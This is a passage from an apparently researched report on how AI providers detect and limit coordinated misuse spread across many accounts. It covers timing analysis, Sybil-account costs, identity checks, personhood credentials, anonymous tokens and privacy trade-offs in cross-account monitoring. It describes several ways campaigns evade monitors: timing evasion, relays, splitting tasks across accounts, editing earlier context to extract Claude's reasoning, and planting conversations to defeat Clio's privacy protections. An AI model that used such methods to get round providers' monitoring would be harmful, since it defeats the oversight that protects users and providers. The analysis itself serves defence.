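This and related timing patterns can extend an investigation from a few known accounts to the rest of a campaign. When Khilar gave the system 20% of a campaign's accounts, it ranked the others above unrelated accounts with an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 within 20 minutes, for several types of campaign software. Some of these tests mixed the campaign's accounts with as many as 3,069 real ones. Searches for artificial campaigns in real traffic failed when no accounts were known at the start. A company that spreads its work over several accounts produces the same pattern as a campaign,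 so timing can show that accounts share software but not that they are doing harm.

A campaign can avoid these patterns, but Khilar found that doing so sometimes slows the campaign down. With tight account quotas and few simultaneous requests allowed, avoiding them cut throughput to 55–61% of normal. This slowdown matters less to an operator who needs four answers than to one who needs millions.

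High volume doesn't put a campaign at the same disadvantage when it relays real customers' requests, as Moonshot's did. If those requests have the same mix of subjects and wording as ordinary traffic, no monitor that reads only requests can tell the two apart. Khilar didn't simulate a relay in the study of request content, and a relay might still be detectable because it mixes several people's conversations in one account. The timing study found two apparent relays in real traffic, with 46 and 56 accounts, although it found one of them only in a later search.

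### What escapes the limit

The limit holds only while the provider has no independent evidence about who receives the answers and no control over what happens next. Sun and colleagues describe several ways to change that.

With reliable linkage, the provider's records differ depending on whether one person or three strangers made the requests. If the accounts asking for the cover letter, the CV and the interview practice all trace back to one verified person, the provider can judge the requests together without penalising three strangers. The evidence has to come from outside the conversations, for example from a payment, an identity check or a credential that limits each person to one account, because a better reading of the same text cannot supply it.

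Making accounts expensive and limiting attempts restrict what an operator can do, even though they don't help the provider tell whether the accounts belong to one operator or to many unrelated users. These measures work less well against tasks split across a few accounts than against high-volume campaigns, because a price that is prohibitive for 20,000 accounts may be trivial for four.

Controls on how answers are used can work even when the operator is unknown. A provider could let an agent run security tools only in an environment the provider supervises, where it can see how the parts are combined. It could also limit the riskiest functions to approved organisations and tie that approval to a particular project. Evidence about outcomes can also help. An employer who reports a fraudulent application adds a fact that was in none of the three conversations, but the report comes after the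 operator has used the answers.

These measures restrict access, and some require users to give up privacy. Controlling use also works better for actions than for information. A provider can withdraw an agent's access to a tool halfway through a task, but it can't take back text the operator has already copied.

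## Can a provider stop one operator from holding thousands of accounts?

A provider can prevent a campaign that needs thousands of accounts by keeping the operator from getting that many, even if it could never have worked out which accounts belonged together. To do this, it has to tie each account to something the operator can't get cheaply in bulk.

### Why someone has to vouch for identities

The basic result on Sybil accounts is about networks in which strangers' computers store files or do calculations for one another. Such a network may keep copies of a file on several machines so that no single failure destroys it, but this helps only if the machines really are different. Douceur proved in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that a network can't ensure that they are without a central authority that vouches for identities, except under unrealistic conditions.

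A network can test strangers without an authority by giving each of them a task that uses up a computer's resources, such as a mathematical puzzle. But the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest machine, so an attacker with 1,000 times that machine's resources can hold 1,000 identities. The network also has to test everyone at the same moment. Otherwise the attacker can solve one puzzle, register an identity and reuse the computer for the next, without limit.

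The network could instead admit newcomers if *q* existing members vouch for them. An attacker who controls *q* identities can then create as many more as they like. If members test newcomers at different times, even an attacker with one ordinary machine can present a different identity to each group of *q* members. With 1,000 honest members and *q* = 50, that yields 20 identities.

An AI provider is better placed to stop Sybil accounts (many accounts run by one operator) than a system with no central authority, because it can refuse anyone who doesn't identify themselves. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, certification by a trusted authority is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil accounts completely. But Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each person gets only one certificate. In practice this takes a manual or in-person check, and the authority also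 has to find and cancel stolen identities.

Many systems implicitly rely on an outside authority. Douceur's example is a storage network that identified machines partly by their internet addresses, and so depended on the bodies that allocate those addresses. Similarly, a provider that asks for a phone number depends on phone companies to keep numbers scarce.

### What a network of accounts costs

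A simple formula gives the cost of keeping a network of accounts running:

daily cost = (requests per day ÷ daily requests per account) × (price of an account ÷ days it survives).

The first fraction is the number of accounts the operator needs at once, and the second is the daily cost of replacing each of them. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day through about 3,500 accounts. Replacing those accounts would cost $350 a day if each cost $1 and lasted ten days, and $87,500 a day, or about 3 cents per request, if each cost $50 and lasted two days. The operator also pays for the model's answers, unless the accounts are funded by stolen cards or free credit.

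In practice, vendors often charge less than $1 to pass a phone check, in which a platform texts a code to a new user. The vendors run banks of SIM cards and receive the codes for their customers. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) presents an index of these prices. The table uses the average prices for the year to July 2025 to calculate the cost of phone checks for a network of 3,500 accounts.

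| Country of the phone number | Price per check | Daily cost if accounts last 10 days | Daily cost if accounts last 2 days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Russia | $0.08 | $28 | $140 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $35 | $175 |
| United States | $0.26 | $91 | $455 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $1,134 | $5,670 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $1,726 | $8,628 |

The prices cover only the phone check, so a complete account would cost more, and the researchers published no figures for AI services. An operator opening AI accounts would probably choose a country where the check is cheap, because only the provider sees the phone number. On WhatsApp and Telegram, which show the number to other users, prices rose by an average of 15% and 12% respectively before national elections, probably because influence campaigns needed local numbers.

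Some phone numbers also fail verification. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% with another. If buyers had to pay for failures, at $0.26 per attempt, a verified account would cost $1.24 with the first vendor and less than $0.29 with the second. Much of the difference depends on whether the vendor uses physical SIM cards or virtual numbers. Virtual numbers often carry data that lets a platform recognise and block them. Blocking them raises an operator's costs but also shuts out honest people who use them.

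Governments can also affect the price. Britain passed a law against SIM farms in 2025. Vendors stopped selling verifications on Russian numbers that September, after Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, but kept selling numbers from other countries.

A phone check alone therefore has little effect on a well-funded laboratory. Even with Japanese numbers and accounts that lasted two days, the Alibaba network would have cost about 0.3 cents per request. The provider can also change the other terms in the formula. A limit of 100 requests a day per account would have forced the operator to hold 30,000 accounts, raising the cost almost ninefold. But the limit wouldn't have affected Moonshot's lightly used accounts.

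### What an account is worth to a reseller

How high a barrier must be depends on what the operator earns from each account. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes services that sell access to AI models for as much as 70–90% below the standard price. Kirk works for Okta, which sells identity checks, but Kirk's report gives specific cases. One service, Poison Claude, had nearly 900 active users. It collected the $100 bonus credits that Amazon's cloud business gives new customers and used them to pay for its own customers' requests.

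If those customers paid 20% of the standard price, each $100 credit would bring in $20. The scheme would lose money if opening an account cost more than $20, far more than a phone check costs. Larger credits justify more effort. Anthropic offers start-ups up to $100,000 in credits, and Google up to $350,000. At the same discount, a reseller could earn $20,000 from the full Anthropic credit, enough to pay for a fairly convincing fake company. Reducing free credit, or giving it only after a stronger check, may therefore deter resellers more than adding another test at sign-up.

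### Payment checks and limits on new accounts

Requiring a payment card makes it harder to open many accounts, but Adler, Hitzig and colleagues point out in *Personhood credentials* (2024) that virtual cards can defeat such checks. Fees are hardest on people with low incomes and may not deter highly profitable abuse.

A provider can also limit how quickly new accounts appear. In one month, Okta recorded more than 105,000 attempts to sign up for an AI video company's free trial from only 251 network addresses, an average of 418 each. Allowing only a few sign-ups per address would have blocked nearly all of them, but it would also block students who share a university's address. Such a limit does much less against an operator who spreads sign-ups over home internet connections, as Alibaba's operator did.

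A provider can also raise an account's limits as it builds a payment history. On the Gemini API, Google caps spending at $250 for a customer who has set up billing. The cap rises to $2,000 once the customer has paid $100 and three days have passed since the first payment. An honest customer faces little more than a short wait, while a thief has to keep a stolen card working for those three days to get the higher cap. But an operator can also stay in the lowest tier, where ten accounts have a combined cap of $2,500.

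A provider can also limit what new accounts can do. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a conversation. Attackers commonly edit this earlier text to make Claude reveal its reasoning, which is encrypted. Few ordinary customers need to edit it, so the restriction makes throwaway accounts less useful for distillation with little effect on other customers.

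### Identity documents and company records

Documents are harder to obtain in bulk than phone numbers. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may require customers to pass checks before using certain models, features or programs. A person has to present a physical government document, and sometimes a selfie, and can verify only one account or organisation. The original rule was looser. In April 2025, Singh reported in the Indian newspaper Business Standard that an ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, which would have allowed about four a year.

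Customers who fail these OpenAI checks can keep the access they already have, so the rule limits the number of verified accounts but not ordinary ones. Anthropic, by contrast, may demand identification when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail this check. It also asks some users for documents during routine checks or when they try to use certain capabilities.

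If every account had required a different person's identity document, Alibaba's operators would have needed 3,500 people at the peak of the campaign. If each account lasted ten days and nobody could verify twice, they would have needed 350 new people a day, or about 32,000 between May and July. They might have found it harder to recruit that many people than to pay them.

An operator may not need a real person for each account to pass identity checks. Adler and colleagues warn that AI tools can produce a realistic selfie of someone holding a driving licence, and that criminals can buy photos of real people with their passports. Requiring a physical document and a live selfie makes such fraud harder, but Adler and colleagues recommend relying less on selfie checks unless other evidence supports them.

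Much of the burden of identity checks falls on honest users. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports complaints from Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, who said that Anthropic suspended their accounts after identity checks. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason. Even users who pass a check can be approved too late. In the Google forum thread *Gemini API blocked because AI Studio identity verification is pending (Hackathon Deadline)*, Prepmind_AI asked for help on the day a project was due to launch. The reply confirmed that prepaid credit could not be used until Google finished the check.

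The identity documents are sensitive too, and SC Media reports that Anthropic's privacy policy also allows it to request a template of the user's facial geometry. Some users have criticised Persona, the company that carries out the checks, over how long it keeps data and its ties to the investor Peter Thiel. Anthropic says Persona holds the images and may use them only for verification and fraud prevention.

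OpenAI may ask businesses for a legal name, an address, a tax or registration number and official records. Registering a company takes more time and money than buying a phone number, and the records give investigators something to trace. But a shell company can pass a records check without revealing who is behind it, and MiniMax ran its reseller through one. A hobbyist or an informal research group may have no company to register.

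### Access tiers for risky capabilities

Providers save their strictest checks for models that are especially useful for hacking. In April 2026, OpenAI was opening such tools to verified users on several tiers, while Anthropic was giving only about 40 organisations access to its Mythos Preview model, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Organisations can now apply to Anthropic for access to Mythos 5.2.

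OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, has two levels, Daybreak Blue and the higher Daybreak Red. According to OpenAI, individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key (a small device that confirms a login) to get Daybreak Blue. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna then refuse fewer of their security requests, but the more capable model Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the customer has Daybreak Red. To use the specialised model GPT-6 Cyber, an organisation needs separate approval and must connect from approved network addresses. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that the identity check for individuals includes the "know your customer" procedures that banks use.

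Google runs background checks on organisations that apply to use its restricted security model, including their security history and ethical conduct. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* forbids partners to share or resell access and requires each employee to log in separately. A single login shared by 50 people would hide which of them had misused it. Only internal security teams may use the model, and the organisation must track what they do.

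Such tiers limit what a large number of accounts can do. An operator with 10,000 ordinary accounts still has no access to the restricted model. Tiers are much less useful against campaigns that need only ordinary abilities, such as writing comments about a road. An operator can also switch to a model with weaker protection. Zhipu, for example, gave up trying to extract Claude Fable's hacking skills after Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results, and its staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model.

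Approved users can lose access through no fault of their own. OpenAI removed some people from Daybreak Blue because of a technical error in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to apply again, but didn't guarantee approval. Losing a security key can be worse, since someone who also loses every other login method and recovery key may never regain the account.

### Stolen and rented accounts

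An operator who uses someone else's account avoids all the checks its owner has passed. Kirk examined a collection of stolen data that criminals had released on Telegram in August 2026. The data came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and included dozens of working API keys and thousands of unexpired session tokens for technology and AI companies. A session token keeps a user logged in, so a thief who copies it may not need a password or a second login step. One victim discovered a bill for $25,000, and another organisation lost nearly $1 million before it stopped the fraud.

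The price of a stolen login then replaces the price of opening an account in the cost formula. Stricter sign-up checks may increase demand for stolen accounts, because an old account with a verified owner becomes worth more. Customers can reduce the damage by setting spending limits on their keys and accepting requests only from their own network addresses. A provider can also watch for sessions that suddenly continue on a different device.

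Kirk recommends passkeys, which replace a password with a secret stored on a device, and says that Okta has not yet seen passkeys used in a campaign of fake sign-ups. That may be only because few services require them at sign-up. A passkey shows that the same device has returned, but not that its owner has no other accounts. It also can't protect a session once a thief has copied its token.

Account renting is harder to prevent because the owner cooperates. The owner can pass an identity check, hand over the account and confirm their identity again whenever the provider asks. Repeated checks raise the rent the operator pays, but they also interrupt honest users.

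### Why friendships help social networks but not AI services

Social networks have another way to find fake accounts, which needs no documents. Fake users can befriend one another as much as they like, but they find it harder to win the friendship of real people. SybilRank, a method that Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues published in 2012, uses this difference in four steps:

1. The network's staff pick some accounts that they know are honest and give them all the trust.
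2. Each account divides its trust equally among its friends.
3. The program repeats this a small number of times, roughly the logarithm of the number of accounts.
4. It divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts. Those at the bottom are the most likely to be fake.

Suppose 1,000 honest users and 1,000 fake ones each have 20 friends, almost all within their own group, and only ten friendships connect the groups. If the trust starts out evenly spread among the honest users, and each passes theirs on in equal shares to their 20 friends, each share is 1/20,000 of the total. The ten connecting friendships pass about 0.05% of the trust to the fakes in each round. After ten rounds, the fakes have about 0.5%, and an average fake account has about 1/200 as much as an honest one. Creating 9,000 more fakes would only divide that 0.5% among more accounts.

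The program has to stop early because trust would otherwise spread evenly across the network. The method also fails if the fakes have many friendships with real users. With 1,000 of these friendships instead of ten, the fakes would hold about a third of the trust after ten rounds. But real networks can be closer to the case with ten. On the Spanish social network Tuenti, about 90% of the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank rated most likely to be fake deserved suspension.

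An AI service has no comparable graph, because its users talk to the model and not to one another. An honest customer who works alone would have no links, and neither would a new fake account. Shared cards and devices can't replace friendships, because they suggest that accounts have the same operator, not that one person trusts another. Asking users to invite or recommend others would create links, but an operator's first accounts could invite all the rest, which is the vouching problem that Douceur described.

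Companies that manage accounts for their staff are the closest equivalent to trusted users who vouch for their friends. A verified employer can vouch for 300 employees, but this is only as reliable as the provider's check of the employer.

### Personhood credentials

A provider may be able to limit each person to one account without knowing who they are. Adler and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, propose a personhood credential, which digitally proves that its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else about them. An issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one. The holder can use it with many services, but neither the issuer nor the services can link those uses, even if they cooperate.

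One way to build this starts with a secret number on the person's phone. The issuer checks that the person hasn't already enrolled, perhaps by looking at a passport, and signs the secret without seeing it. When the person signs up with an AI provider, the phone computes

pseudonym = *F*(secret, provider's name),

where *F* is a function that nobody can feasibly reverse. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the provider that the pseudonym comes from a secret the issuer has signed, without revealing the secret. A second sign-up with the same provider produces the same pseudonym, so the provider can refuse it. Another provider gets a different pseudonym and can't match the two.

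The credential also makes bans last longer, because the provider can refuse a banned pseudonym when it returns. An operator who loses an account today can buy a new phone number and open another, but with personhood credentials they would need another person's credential.

Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single authority can decide who may go online. Each person could obtain one credential from each issuer, and a service might allow more than one account per credential. With three issuers and three accounts per credential, a person could hold nine accounts, so a network of 3,500 accounts would need the credentials of at least 389 people. That would be a serious obstacle for a distillation campaign, but one person would still have more than enough accounts for a task split into four parts.

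People could also lend or sell their credentials. The paper warns of "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and then hand them over to machines, much as workers today are paid a fraction of a cent to solve a picture puzzle for a bot. Credentials that expire or need regular renewal would make this more expensive. A single careless or corrupt issuer could also supply credentials to thousands of people who don't exist.

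Monitors would lose some evidence too. If a credential replaced the phone number, card and document, the provider could no longer see that 50 accounts shared a card or that their owners lived at one address. Fifty people who lent their credentials to the same operator would look unrelated. The provider could still see the timing and content of their requests and their network addresses, because the credential hides only the links that using it would create. Allowing only one account per credential would make up for some of the loss, because everything a person did with that provider would appear in one history.

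British Columbia, Canada, has a digital person credential that Adler and colleagues consider especially relevant. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a later study of how to design such systems, explains that others scan a person's iris to check that they have not already enrolled. The best-known of these is World, co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered World to stop collecting iris scans in Spain.

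A government that issues credentials might also force services to hand over records. People without the required documents could lose access to services, and some might speak less freely if they doubted that the system was anonymous.

OpenAI and Anthropic have so far taken a different approach. Their identity checks require a physical document and don't accept mobile driving licences, although Adler and colleagues suggest digital licences as one basis for personhood credentials. A credential for individuals also doesn't suit a business customer whose software sends requests on behalf of thousands of people.

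### Anonymous tokens that limit requests

A provider could even limit each person's requests without keeping an account history. It would give every verified person a fixed number of digital tokens a day, say 200, and each request would use one. If nobody sold or lent tokens, making 3 million requests a day would take at least 15,000 people.

The tokens are anonymous because of a technique called a blind signature. The user's device picks a random token *t* and a second random number *r*, and sends the provider *t* × *r*ᵉ, where *e* is a public number. The random factor hides *t*. The provider signs what it receives by raising it to a secret power *d*, chosen so that (*r*ᵉ)ᵈ = *r*, which gives

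(*t* × *r*ᵉ)ᵈ = *t*ᵈ × *r*.

The device divides by *r* to get *t*ᵈ, a valid signature on a token the provider has never seen. (The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large number, and real systems first scramble *t* to prevent forgery.) When the user uses the token, the provider can check that the signature is valid and that nobody has used *t* before, but it can't tell whose token it is. Privacy Pass, an internet standard from 2024, uses this kind of token to let people skip puzzles that test whether they are human.

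This protects honest users well, but it removes most of the information a cross-account monitor uses. If users spend a new token on every request and reveal nothing else, the monitor can't link any two requests to the same person. Sun and colleagues found split tasks hardest to stop in this situation. The tokens are also easy to pass on, so someone who needs only 20 a day could sell the other 180 to a reseller.

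## What does monitoring across users cost in privacy, and how far can the cost be cut?

If a provider wants to keep the links that anonymous tokens remove, it has to protect users in other ways, mainly by limiting how long it stores conversations, who can read them and how much the results reveal.

### What changes for people nobody suspects

A cross-account monitor has to keep each conversation, or something computed from it, until related ones arrive. It also compares each person's conversations with those of strangers. When it links accounts, it guesses which people share a payment card, a device or a daily routine.

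Most people affected by this monitoring have done nothing wrong. To find the 200 fake residents, the monitor has to process comments by real ones, and an investigator who opens the cluster may learn which of them oppose the road. Linking accounts can also reveal private relationships, such as a couple who share a card.

The stored conversations can be very personal. In a sample of 5,000 conversations with Claude, Tamkin and colleagues found that about 10% contained details that could identify a person or a specific organisation or community. At that rate, a service that handles 10 million conversations a day and keeps them for 30 days would hold about 30 million such conversations at any time.

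### The case for and against

Providers argue that they can't find some campaigns without monitoring across users. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that its classifiers can detect state-sponsored espionage and data extortion only by analyzing many requests together. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that stolen business credentials are hard to detect unless the provider can see that traffic has become abnormal. Monitoring for stolen credentials also protects the customer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) argues that wider context helps distinguish legitimate activity from misuse, so it may clear some users whose requests look suspicious in isolation.

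The legal scholar Daniel Solove describes the main objection, which he calls aggregation, in *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006). Facts that each reveal little can reveal a great deal once someone combines them. A cross-account monitor combines facts in this way about innocent people as well as those misusing the AI.

Removing names doesn't fully answer this objection. Tamkin and colleagues cite work on group privacy by Linnet Taylor, Luciano Floridi and Bart van der Sloot, which concerns harm to communities rather than to identified individuals. For example, a report that members of a small congregation often ask how to leave could hurt all of them without naming anyone. Tamkin and colleagues also acknowledge that a tool like Clio could be used against civil liberties, and that some users may find its existence invasive. The civil-liberties experts they consulted were concerned about government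 access to the data, among other things.

Government access is especially hard to guard against, because a company's rules for its own staff don't stop a court from ordering it to hand over data. But the company can't hand over data it has deleted or has no key to decrypt.

Whether the monitoring is proportionate depends partly on how many campaigns it catches that other evidence would have missed. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives that number. Anthropic says it generally finds reseller accounts through metadata and irregular activity, so those cases do little to justify storing everyone's text. The case for storing text is stronger when a hacking project is divided among accounts that share no payment details.

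### Clio's protections and the audits

Clio, Anthropic's tool for grouping similar conversations, has four layers of protection when the company uses it for research:

1. The model that summarises each conversation has instructions to leave out names and other private details.
2. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
3. The model that describes each cluster has the same instructions to leave out private information.
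4. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals private information.

Tamkin and colleagues measured the effect with an automated auditor, a model that rates text from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). A rating of 3, which they consider acceptable, means the text might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. The share of texts rated 1 or 2 fell from about 10% of raw conversations to 1.5% of summaries. Almost all cluster descriptions scored 5, a few scored 4, and none scored lower.

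Clio's auditor was right 98% of the time on a test set of 1,237 descriptions, about half of which contained invented private details. This is good evidence that Clio removes obvious identifiers, but weaker evidence that it removes subtle ones, because language models both remove the details and check the results, and may miss the same clues each time.

Outside researchers have since tested the system's privacy protections. Anthropic has renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights". In a 2026 pilot, the company let groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR design studies of about 250,000 conversations each (Anthropic, 2026). The groups received only cluster descriptions and counts. Before publishing these results, Anthropic gave them to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to identify someone.

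Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that no users were identified, but one cluster was traced to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description echoed distinctive wording from the software. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster in future studies.

The appendix also gives an example of how readers can infer a count that Clio hides. If a cluster of 100 conversations has 70 with low frustration and 29 with medium frustration, the one that Clio left out must have had high frustration. Anthropic treats such an inference as a privacy harm only if it helps reveal something about an identifiable person or group.

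### The safety version can be traced to accounts

These results don't apply to the separate version of Clio that Anthropic uses to find misuse. Staff can trace that version's results back to accounts. Tamkin and colleagues explain that it also drops the minimum cluster sizes and the final check.

Coordinated misuse would be hard to stop if monitoring showed only large clusters and left out account names. A minimum of 50 accounts would have hidden the Bangladeshi operation, which had 29. Even if the cluster had been large enough to appear, Anthropic would not have known which accounts to ban without their names.

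Privacy in the safety version therefore depends on restricting access. Imperial's specialists audited only what an outsider could learn from published summaries. Anthropic's threat model for the audit explicitly excludes the company's internal use of the tool and the security of its infrastructure, where a dishonest employee or an intruder would do the most damage.

The research and safety uses also overlap a little. When a research study finds a cluster of prohibited activity, Anthropic passes the aggregated result to its safety team, which would need its own tools to find the accounts involved.

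### A dispute over planted conversations

Minimum group sizes protect people only if the accounts in a group belong to different people. In *CLIOPATRA*, Meenatchi Sundaram Muthu Selva Annamalai, Emiliano De Cristofaro and Peter Kairouz simulated an attack on Clio that exploits this weakness. The attacker knew a few facts about a target and planted conversations that Clio would group with the target's. The group then met the minimum size, even though all but one of its conversations came from the attacker. The attacker also used the planted text to manipulate the models that wrote the summaries.

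The researchers ran the attack on a local copy of Clio, using artificial medical conversations mixed with real ones from a public dataset. An attacker who knew only the target's age, gender and one symptom could learn the illness in up to 65% of cases, and the attack was almost never wrong when it produced an answer. The success rate fell when Clio processed more conversations, such as 100,000. The automated privacy check missed major leaks.

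Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult for the likely reward. It publishes a study's sampling period only afterwards, so an outsider wouldn't know when to plant conversations. The planted text would also have to be picked in the random sample and get past human reviewers.

Random sampling is a strong defence against planted conversations. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, an attacker who needs 49 planted conversations in the sample would have to send about 49,000. Any particular conversation of the target's would still have only a 0.1% chance of being included, however many the attacker sends.

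Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, might learn a study's design in advance, and that operators already send AI services huge numbers of automated conversations. They think an audit should assume a stronger attacker than seems most likely today. This is a good reason to test planted conversations before expanding the programme, but the 65% figure isn't an estimate of the risk to a Claude user. Kairouz also helped design a rival system, Urania, which relies on a mathematical guarantee.

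### What differential privacy allows a monitor to see

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a published result. The program adds random noise, so the result would be almost as likely if that record were missing. In the simplest version, a program *M* has ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets *x* and *x*′ that differ by one record and any set of possible results *E*,

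Pr[*M*(*x*) is in *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x*′) is in *E*].

A smaller ε gives more privacy. Suppose a record is one account's whole history and ε is 0.1, so e^ε is about 1.11. If a report has a 10% chance of mentioning some topic when a particular account is left out, it has at most an 11.1% chance when that account is included.

A group of *k* accounts can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^(*k*ε), which is 1.65 for five accounts when ε is 0.1. The same limit applies to any alarm based on the protected results. If the alarm goes off by mistake in 1% of weeks, it can detect a campaign of *k* accounts in at most 1% × e^(*k*ε) of weeks.

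| Accounts in the campaign | Largest change in probability, with ε = 0.1 | Highest possible detection rate, with false alarms in 1% of weeks |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.11 times | 1.1% |
| 5 | 1.65 times | 1.6% |
| 29 | 18 times | 18% |
| 50 | 148 times | Over 99% |
| 3,500 | About 10¹⁵² times | No practical limit |

The guarantee therefore nearly hides a task split across five accounts, but it doesn't protect Alibaba's thousands of accounts as a group. Even when the limit is high, the provider can find a campaign only if the campaign stands out from ordinary traffic.

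Suppose the provider counts the accounts that used a certain prompt template, then adds noise from the Laplace distribution, a common choice. With ε at 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14. Five extra accounts would be too few to distinguish from the noise, but 2,000 would raise the count by about 140 standard deviations. If one account could affect ten such counts, each count would need ten times as much noise, and the same 2,000 accounts would raise it by only about 14 standard deviations.

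Privacy protection also weakens with each report the provider publishes. Thirty daily reports with an ε of 0.1 each have a combined ε of up to 3, so an account that is active every day could change the probability of some combination of reports by a factor of 20. Repeated reports can help expose a small, persistent campaign, but they weaken everyone else's protection to the same extent.

A useful list of suspects can't meet the guarantee. With ε at 0.1, if an account that took part in a campaign appears on the list 90% of the time, it would have to appear at least 81% of the time even if its data were missing. To name accounts, the provider has to take a step outside the guarantee, such as letting authorised staff open the conversations behind an alert. Any innocent people in the same cluster then lose the guarantee's protection too.

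### Urania: summaries with a mathematical guarantee

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies differential privacy to summaries of chatbot conversations. The system, built at Google, computes embeddings of the conversations and finds cluster centres with a noisy version of k-means. It adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters that seem too small. A language model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes each cluster's summary from the most common keywords, without seeing any conversations.

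The guarantee doesn't depend on a model obeying an instruction to omit names, but it reduces detail. The researchers compared Urania with a simplified copy of Clio on a public set of conversations. Urania covered 72% of the copy's topics at the loosest privacy setting and 8% at the strictest, while the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. With the noise switched off, it covered 91%.

Even the strictest setting was much looser than the ε = 0.1 example. Its total ε, summed over the clusters, their sizes, the keywords and the keyword list, is about 5, so one conversation could change a result's probability by a factor of up to 148. This is a worst-case limit, and Urania leaked less than the simplified Clio in a test attack.

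Urania also protects individual conversations rather than whole accounts, so someone with 100 conversations on one subject gets a much weaker guarantee than someone with one. A misuse monitor would need to protect all of a user's conversations and process new ones as they arrive, both of which Liu, Cohen and colleagues describe as open problems.

Google has nevertheless used Urania on more than public test data. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes how Google used it to study what people ask its image tool, Nano Banana, to create, because the researchers couldn't view individual conversations or images. The method suits broad trends, but a new campaign of 30 accounts would probably be among the first things lost from the results.

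### Who keeps business customers' conversations?

Many businesses avoid these risks by contract. Under zero data retention, the provider doesn't keep a customer's prompts or the model's answers after processing them. It can still check each request as it arrives, but has no stored text to compare with later requests.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering this option by default for its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It now keeps their prompts and answers for 30 days. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already stored their conversations. The rule also covers access through other companies' clouds. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, blocked requests to the two models unless the customer had agreed to share data with the provider.

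Anthropic says its staff can't read the retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a log that the reviewers can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

Banks, hospitals and law firms had trouble accepting even this. According to Anthropic, many customers have rules about who may see privileged legal material or reports on drug safety, and would have had to notify their own clients and change contracts.

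In August, OpenAI offered an alternative called Private Safety Processing, which keeps content on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions and send OpenAI only the type and severity of an alert. The customer sees the full alert and can choose to share evidence in an appeal. OpenAI was testing the system with early customers in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), and began the rollout on 22 September, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*.

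In September, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, developed with more than 100 customers. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage and have their staff review the alerts. In November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30 days as the default minimum retention period, including for the new Fable 5.2, so the change was less complete than CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* makes it sound. Eligible customers could use the Fable models without retention for their internal business applications, but only until the new system was ready for them.

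Neither company says whether its system compares data from different customers. If it doesn't, a campaign spread across ten customers' accounts will look like ten smaller ones. Comparing the customers' data would require a shared record, even if it contained only embeddings. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), says a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information.

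Who receives the alert also matters. A company whose credentials have been stolen will want to know at once, but an operator posing as an ordinary customer would learn from the alert that its campaign had been noticed. OpenAI can at least act on an alert's category and severity. Under Anthropic's system, the flags go to the customer, so Anthropic's initial check of that customer matters more.

When OpenAI announced the system, it hadn't yet published the technical details, so outsiders couldn't verify its privacy claim, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. The system also doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans.

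### What other designs can no longer detect

A provider could keep only metadata, such as payment details and request times. This would still expose many reseller networks, but it would miss a task split across accounts with separate cards and devices. It would also make innocent groups harder to clear, since investigators couldn't check what the accounts were doing. Metadata can still reveal private information, such as who works or lives together.

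Keeping data for a short time limits what a thief or a government can obtain, but it also means missing slow campaigns. If a task is split into four requests that arrive over two months, a 30-day store never contains all of them. The provider can partly make up for this by keeping weekly counts after it deletes the text. Those counts may be enough to detect a large campaign, but they won't let the provider link the four requests.

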